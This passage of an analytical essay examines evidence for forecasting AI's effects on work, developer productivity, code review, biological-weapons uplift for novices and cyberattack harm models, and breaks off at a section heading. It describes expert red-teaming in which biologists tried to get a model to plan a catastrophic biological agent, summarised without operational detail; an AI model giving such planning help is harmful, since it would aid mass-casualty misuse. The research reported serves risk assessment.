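The spring version got attention mostly as employment news. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported that AI would change how people work but not replace them on a large scale. But the study measures capability and contains no data on hiring or on firms' use of AI. Mertens told Murray that the success rates don't mean "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today".

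One reason is that the examples, like GDPval's requests, contain everything the AI needs, while at work some of that information may be hard to supply or legally restricted. The study also excludes tasks in which the AI would have to open files, use other software or go back and forth with a colleague. One four-hour example is to make a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but the AI could only answer in text. On Epoch AI's own office tasks, even models from 2026 fell short of the employee standard.

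As on GDPval, the graders didn't have to use the work they accepted, and here they were guessing what a manager would think. One hotel staff roster included an unsupported claim that it stayed within the limits on working hours. The worker marked it down for being confusing and missing steps, but a less careful grader might have accepted it.

The sample probably makes AI look better than it would across all text-based work. Mertens and colleagues suspect that hard-to-survey occupations are also hard to automate, and the spring data over-represented office jobs.

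Even a correct success rate isn't enough to work out the time saved, because somebody still has to check the answers. METR (2026) similarly warns that doubling its own measure, the time horizon, doesn't double the amount of automation, and that working out the speed-up requires records of how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

### Whether workers would see it coming

Mertens and colleagues conclude from the flat curve that workers will probably have time to prepare. "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt," Mertens told Murray.

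That follows only if success on each worker's own tasks rises gradually, and the study measures averages over many tasks. For example, AI might always succeed on 60 of 100 hour-long tasks one year and always fail on the other 40, then always succeed on 8 of those 40 the next year as well. The average would rise by only 8 points, but for the people who do those 8 tasks, AI would have gone from useless to reliable in a year. Each model answered an example only once, so this pattern would look the same in the MIT data as a small improvement on every task.

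METR's repeated runs are closer to the sudden version. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI system that tried the same task several times either always succeeded or always failed. We would expect about 60% if success depended only on the task's length and the system's general ability. METR's tasks are software tasks, and the pattern may be weaker where many answers are acceptable.

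Nguyen and Fithian read the MIT result as evidence that human working time is a poor predictor of AI success on these tasks. This is different from claiming that progress is gradual. METR had the same problem when it tried to measure time horizons for understanding video. If task length doesn't predict which tasks AI will take over next, a worker has no particular reason to feel safe because her tasks are long or to worry because they are short. She would need to try each new model on her own work to find out whether a change was near.

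## Software development: predicted and measured effects of AI tools

Software developers adopted AI tools earlier than people in most other professions, and their version control systems record every change to the code. This makes software a good field for checking whether people who try AI on their own work can tell how much it helps. In early 2025, METR timed a group of experienced developers and found that AI had slowed them down, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgement still matters to anyone who bases forecasts on workers' reports.

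### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old on average. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real work for the trial, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task, so nobody could choose the easy tasks for either condition. (METR assigned 25 early tasks differently, but leaving them out barely changes the result.) When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most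 used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers reported their own working times, including the time they spent on corrections after a colleague's review. They also recorded their screens. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the videos and 24% based on the reported times, so the reported times seem reliable.

In all they completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect from the equation

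log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's prediction of the time without AI. Including *F* matters because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. The raw averages differ by 34%, but after this correction e^β − 1 is 0.19, which means that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, and it gets somewhat wider if the calculation treats the 16 developers as a sample from a larger group. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size.

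### The predictions

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them details of the study and the projects, and paid them more for accurate answers. The table converts everyone's answers into the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
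| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The experts' optimism fit the evidence they had. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster, and in an earlier trial developers using AI built a simple web server 56% faster. But the researchers set the tasks in both trials. Developers who have maintained the same code for five years already know much of what an AI tool would look up for them, and anyone applying the earlier results to them needed to allow for that.

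Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code. AI slowed the developers more on types of tasks they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and in the recordings they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. One developer complained that AI made edits in the wrong place, as a newcomer to the project might. Another knew that one odd line had to stay because older data depended on it, but the model had no access to that information. These explanations rest on small subsets of the tasks and on interviews, so they are much less certain than the overall result.

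### Developers as judges of their own speed

The developers were wrong about whether AI saved time overall, but they knew their work well in other respects. Their predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They also had some idea of where AI would help most, since there was no slowdown on the tasks where they had predicted the biggest savings.

The developers had little chance to notice the mistake, because each did a task only once and never saw how long it would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, which is easy to confuse with being faster, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. It seems reasonable to trust practitioners on which tasks suit AI better than others, but not to use their estimates of time saved in a forecast without a measured comparison.

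More recent self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may lean towards those with strong views.

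Even if survey respondents report their speed-up accurately, it can differ from the gain in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. She is ten times as fast at that task, but if she wouldn't have made the chart without AI, her work has gained only what the chart is worth. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models this choice of tasks. In the model, the speed-up is smallest when measured on the tasks people did before AI and largest on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value lies between the two. A forecaster who took the survey's threefold speed-up as a threefold rise in output would be confusing speed with value, as well as trusting self-reports.

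### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026 and that the trial understates the gain.

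The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One developer said "my head's going to explode" if he had to do too much the old way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

This biases the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it would cut her total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If she keeps three of the five tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the remaining seven would take 70 hours without AI and 60 with it, and the measured saving drops to 14%. The measured saving drops further if the developers who gain most don't take part.

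Other problems were that one developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI, and that people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same bias, since one participant said afterwards that he would be unlikely to give up AI for half his tasks again.

Reanalysis doesn't recover the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, or 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. Anyone who cited the 2025 slowdown as a forecast for 2026 was probably wrong, but we can't determine from the second trial by how much.

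METR's list of publications from September 2026 includes no newer trial comparing work with and without AI. The pilot in the first section, in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, avoids the problem because nobody has to give up AI, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next.

### Passing the tests and passing review

At the time of the first trial, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. Automated tests score each answer. In the projects themselves, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers reads it and decides whether to merge it into the code.

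METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. To allow for differences of taste, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

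Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the tests did. A forecast that treated a benchmark score as the share of real problems AI could finish alone would have been too high by about that much.

Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards. Maintainers want short code that follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone. They also expect tests and documentation with a change, although METR told them to ignore missing tests here, which favoured the models. Some of these rules are in a project's guidelines, but often only the maintainers know the others, such as where a change belongs or which old behaviour must be kept.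 Automatic tests won't check these unwritten rules unless someone has written a test for them.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may fail a different fix that is just as good. This was rare in METR's sample. The 31 answers that had failed the tests covered 27 problems, and maintainers judged an answer to be good for only one of those problems.

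The study doesn't show that AI was unable to write acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, whereas people normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality. By April 2026, METR reported that AI agents could rebuild a 16,000-line program. The 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to current models, but a forecaster would still want maintainers to check a new score before relying on it.

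### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

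It's less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then compared that change with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. This gives a gain of about 1.5-fold. Output rose by only about 12% when developers first adopted the tools, and the rest of the gain was associated with heavier use. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at about the same time in early 2026, so better models or something else could have caused it. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use the tools, and busy developers may use AI more because they have more to do.

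The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI was associated with a 44% rise in output in repositories started since 2022, but only a 12% rise in older ones, and the smaller rise could be chance. This fits METR's trial, in which everyone worked on old code, and would have given a forecaster reason not to apply the 2025 slowdown to the whole industry.

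The bottleneck moved to code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65, roughly what we'd expect from having 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved many more without commenting.

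Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes without human review. A forecaster who assumed that a person had to review every change would have expected output to stop growing once reviewers could not keep up. So far there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. But that measure does not capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

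Human review hasn't declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories of AI code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI involvement, but that gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the heaviest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so part of the gap between fleet operators and other contributors predates the agents.

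### From lines of code to releases

Even a merged pull request is only part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happens at each later stage, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

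| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The gain was much smaller in files than in lines of code, perhaps partly because AI writes longer code than people do. It also dropped sharply after the pull request stage. Agents can write a pull request by themselves, but people still have to review it, decide which projects are worth pursuing, and judge when a version is ready to publish.

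To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines output from the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. At σ = 0, the output can't replace any human effort. The estimates fit σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

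With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by only 26%. This is the same kind of ceiling as in the ten-hour job, and it applies again at every later stage. A tool that made reviewing or publishing slightly easier could therefore add more releases than one that wrote code much faster.

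The study isn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues found no such effect when they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. However, their estimate for autocomplete, a 40% rise in commits, is higher than the 26% gain in earlier field experiments. Release counts are also hard to interpret, because a release can contain one small fix or a year's work. If AI users put more into each version, 30% more releases could mean much more than 30% more software.

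Anyone who forecast software output from the amount of code, or even from pull requests, would still have been far too optimistic. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of the four, and more apps now have almost no users. This may be because the new apps are poor, in which case better AI could help. Or people may have limited time to find and try new apps, which faster programming wouldn't change.

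## Laboratory biology: tacit skill and the risk of misuse

Experienced developers have knowledge of their code that AI tools lack, which limits how much the tools add to their output. In biology, tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, may also limit how much harm AI can help someone do. Language models can explain laboratory work with viruses and bacteria in great detail, but researchers disagree about whether an untrained person could act on the explanation or would fail for lack of tacit knowledge. Researchers can't test this by letting novices try to build a weapon, so forecasters rely on history, expert opinion and trials with harmless substitutes.

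### Skill as a barrier

The argument that skill protects us began with nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that some of the skill needed to design a bomb exists only in the designers. If they died without training successors, a country would have to reinvent much of it. Their best example is the Soviet copy of an early American bomb, which they retell in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the American original. Part of that time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so missing skill doesn't explain the whole delay.

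Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, extended the argument to biological weapons. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a weapon that a Soviet institute in Russia designed for production at a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory had extensive protocols and samples, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until the institute's scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment and conditions took three more years. Published science also leaves out a lot. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her later book, mentions a virus study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was reported in an eight-page journal article.

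Her most direct point about AI is that novices can't tell when its advice is wrong, because anyone who knew enough to notice would have little need for it. She also points out that producing an organism is an early stage of making a weapon, and that each later stage takes different skills. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, has long criticised analysts for concentrating on written knowledge and overlooking tacit knowledge, according to Patel's account of a talk Vogel gave in 2013. In a more recent article, Vogel accepts that AI could become a concern for bioweapons but calls the possibility distant.

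These histories are weaker evidence about a lone novice. The Soviet and American programmes aimed to produce large amounts of a dependable weapon, and someone who would settle for a smaller amount or a less reliable weapon might need much less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that people willing to take short cuts could perhaps put together a crude nuclear device fairly quickly.

### Skill that people can learn from text or practice

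In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From this and other cases, they list what makes a technical project succeed and argue that language models can describe those elements in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and judged the guidance accurate.

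This is good evidence that somebody can write the guidance down, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could follow it, because the two researchers assessed conversations and no novice tried the answers in a laboratory.

Scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biology tests for AI, make the case from their own experience at the bench. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers everything from handling basic equipment to solving problems that no manual mentions. They estimate how long each skill takes to learn:

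| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The Soviet factory's problems fall mostly in the last two rows of the table. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, which many thousands of students learn every year. But students usually have teachers, and people who learned these skills long ago estimated the times in the table. Even if the two sides agreed on every row, they could still disagree about which skills a malicious novice would need.

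### Estimates of the risk in 2025

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the experts, 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. Both groups then estimated the chance again under various assumptions, including 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

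| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would require AI companies to keep their models' weights private and block attempts to get around the models' rules. The law would also require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. By these numbers, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

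The written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why an experiment went wrong. *Bio hazards* (2026), an article on AI and bioterrorism, reports that three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%. Most people in the study thought AI wouldn't match the best team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

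Taken literally, the first group's estimates meant that this result should have raised the risk fivefold, to 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different group in the second half of 2025, after o3's result, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The difference between the groups may explain some of this. It also seems likely that the first group had pictured an AI that could both do well on the test and really help people in a laboratory, and o3's early pass had shown only the first. The original numbers fit this explanation, because they imply that the experts thought a pass was unlikely but would greatly raise the risk. An overall estimate of 0.3%, alongside 1.5% if AI passes, implies at most a 20% chance of passing (0.3 / 1.5), even if the risk without a pass were zero. This figure is approximate, since medians from a group needn't add up exactly.

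### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether the help carries over to practical work. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological fields. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and others.

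An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous biology questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled parts of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They got goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

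The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people (6.6%) did so with the internet alone, and four (5.2%) did so with both the internet and AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

AI may have helped more with parts of the work than with the whole. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference was larger and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but counting only those people loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

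Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

### What the null result rules out

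The researchers had designed the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the novices' odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

The interval around the main ratio includes the effect the researchers had planned for, a ratio of 2.15 (40.4% to 18.8%). The success rate is better established, since four successes among 77 people point to a true rate of roughly 2% to 13% for novices like these. The trial therefore rules out that mid-2025 AI models would have got a large share of beginners through the core tasks in eight weeks. It doesn't rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success, and a doubling could matter for rare and catastrophic misuse.

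Some of the trial's conditions would have made the work easier than in real life. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to join into one project. Other conditions, such as the ban on studying at home or asking anyone for help, would have made it harder. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, teams, or people who are unusually good at using AI.

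The study's biggest limitation may be its date. Participants got access to GPT-5 two weeks before the study ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so most of the work relied on models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The low success rates are consistent with the tacit-skill argument, but other details fit it less well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone work on video seems to have taught participants skills that are hard to put into text, even without a mentor.

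The AI group did worse on only one of the five tasks, which involved assembling DNA, and much of that task's difficulty was in planning. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. By the new count, 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, 29 of them also used a method that could work, and 12 succeeded.

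So 12 of the 29 people who had a chance succeeded, or 41%, whereas the original count implied 12 of 56, or 21%. If AI had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

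Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Their employers had already argued that tacit knowledge is an overrated barrier, but the notebooks are stronger evidence than that argument. The notebooks also support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on one point. The novices mostly didn't notice the bad advice, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. If models stop giving bad advice, novices will have less need to notice it, so this barrier could fall without anyone becoming more skilled.

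### Forecasts of the trial

Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions on other subjects) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for completing the core tasks.

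| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected too much. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, followed by the biosecurity experts. This ranking isn't certain because there were only 17 virologists, but it held in more than three quarters of the institute's resampling checks.

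The virologists mainly misjudged how often novices succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, or 1.3-fold, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks is also 1.3-fold, although it is very uncertain. A virologist who has done a procedure hundreds of times may no longer notice what makes it hard, which is a known problem with tacit knowledge. Practitioners may therefore be poor judges of how often novices fail, even when they have a fair idea of how much a written answer helps.

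After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. They didn't expect that result soon. Their median forecast for success with AI was 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% for 2030.

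Those forecasts look low. Parry and colleagues collected them before the notebook analysis showed how many failures began with advice that newer models get right. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a very narrow range given that the forecasters had just overestimated the previous result about fivefold. According to *Bio hazards*, Active Site was planning in May 2026 to run a second trial later that year, which will test the forecasts directly.

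### How AI companies set their thresholds

AI companies set risk thresholds, levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A company could once use a written test to show that its model was below the threshold, because a model that knew less than the experts probably couldn't help anyone much. That stopped working in 2025. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

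The trial showed that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, even though a low score had been good evidence of safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Their filters also block some legitimate research questions.

Companies now also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the quality of that help. Anthropic asked biologists to use its Mythos model to plan a catastrophic biological agent. Even the best plans had flaws, and one evaluator found steps that would have guaranteed failure. The company's models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas when an expert proposed them.

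Anthropic has also run uplift studies with experts. Biologists with doctorates who used Mythos or Opus worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those who had only the internet. But every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The evaluators judged these protocols on paper. A trained biologist might find the error after one failed attempt, so these errors are less reassuring about misuse by experts than about misuse by novices.

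The newest tests require more than textbook knowledge, but they are still done on a computer. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked GPT-6.2 to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. Because the results were unpublished, the model can't have read the answers. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in reading raw, often ambiguous experimental data, which takes judgement that biologists usually learn by practice.

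Trials with people measure the practical part, but they are slow. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. Cost is a smaller problem, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while companies use the benchmarks for each release. Safeguards would have to be ready before a trial showed they were needed.

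The plan depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release. A company can do that with a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would also be much harder to run, and building real weapon components to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

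## Cyberattack risk models: from test scores to estimates of harm

The biology thresholds describe what a model can do, so a company whose model reaches one still doesn't know how much harm to expect or how much of it a safeguard would prevent. For cyberattacks, a team led by Malcolm Murray at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate the harm in dollars. Security practitioners divide an attack into stages. Experts then estimate how an AI with a given test score would change the attacker's chances at each stage, and a computer model combines their answers into an estimate of expected harm.

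The team's forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, compares this approach to nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of the findings. But the study had identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year developed from such faults. SaferAI hopes rough numbers for AI will be similarly useful, because critics can point to the ones they dispute.

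### The formula and an invented example

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors:

expected yearly harm = N × F × P × D

*N* is the number of attackers, *F* the attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the damage per success. An attempt succeeds only if every stage does, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

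where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage once the attacker has completed the stages before it. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 goals. The team keeps only the stages whose failure would stop the attack.

The team first uses past incidents to estimate every factor for a world without AI, and a security expert reviews the figures. To test such reviews, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is reassuring about the figures without AI, although the team tested only one reviewer.

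Here is an invented attack with four stages:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of success at each stage | 60%, 50%, 40%, 50% | 70%, 60%, 50%, 50% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6% | 10.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $12 million | $34.7 million |

None of the experts' estimates rises by more than a quarter, yet the harm almost triples because the increases multiply. Errors multiply too. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that they have the total number of attempts with AI right to within a factor of three either way, the damage to within a factor of three, and the chance of success to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

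exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 5.5

and the 90% range for the harm runs from about $6 million to $190 million. If all three errors went the same way, the factor would be 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and the range would run from $2 million to over $600 million.

The distribution in the independent case averages about $59 million, well above the central estimate of $35 million, because the high values are far from the centre. SaferAI gets its ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's stated range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts.

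Some errors affect the estimates with and without AI alike. If there are really 100 attackers instead of 50, both totals are too low, but the ratio between them hardly changes. The model may therefore still be useful for judging whether AI increases harm, even though the $12 million estimated without AI falls inside the range with AI. SaferAI accordingly recommends using its results to compare risks and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

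### What experts made of a test score

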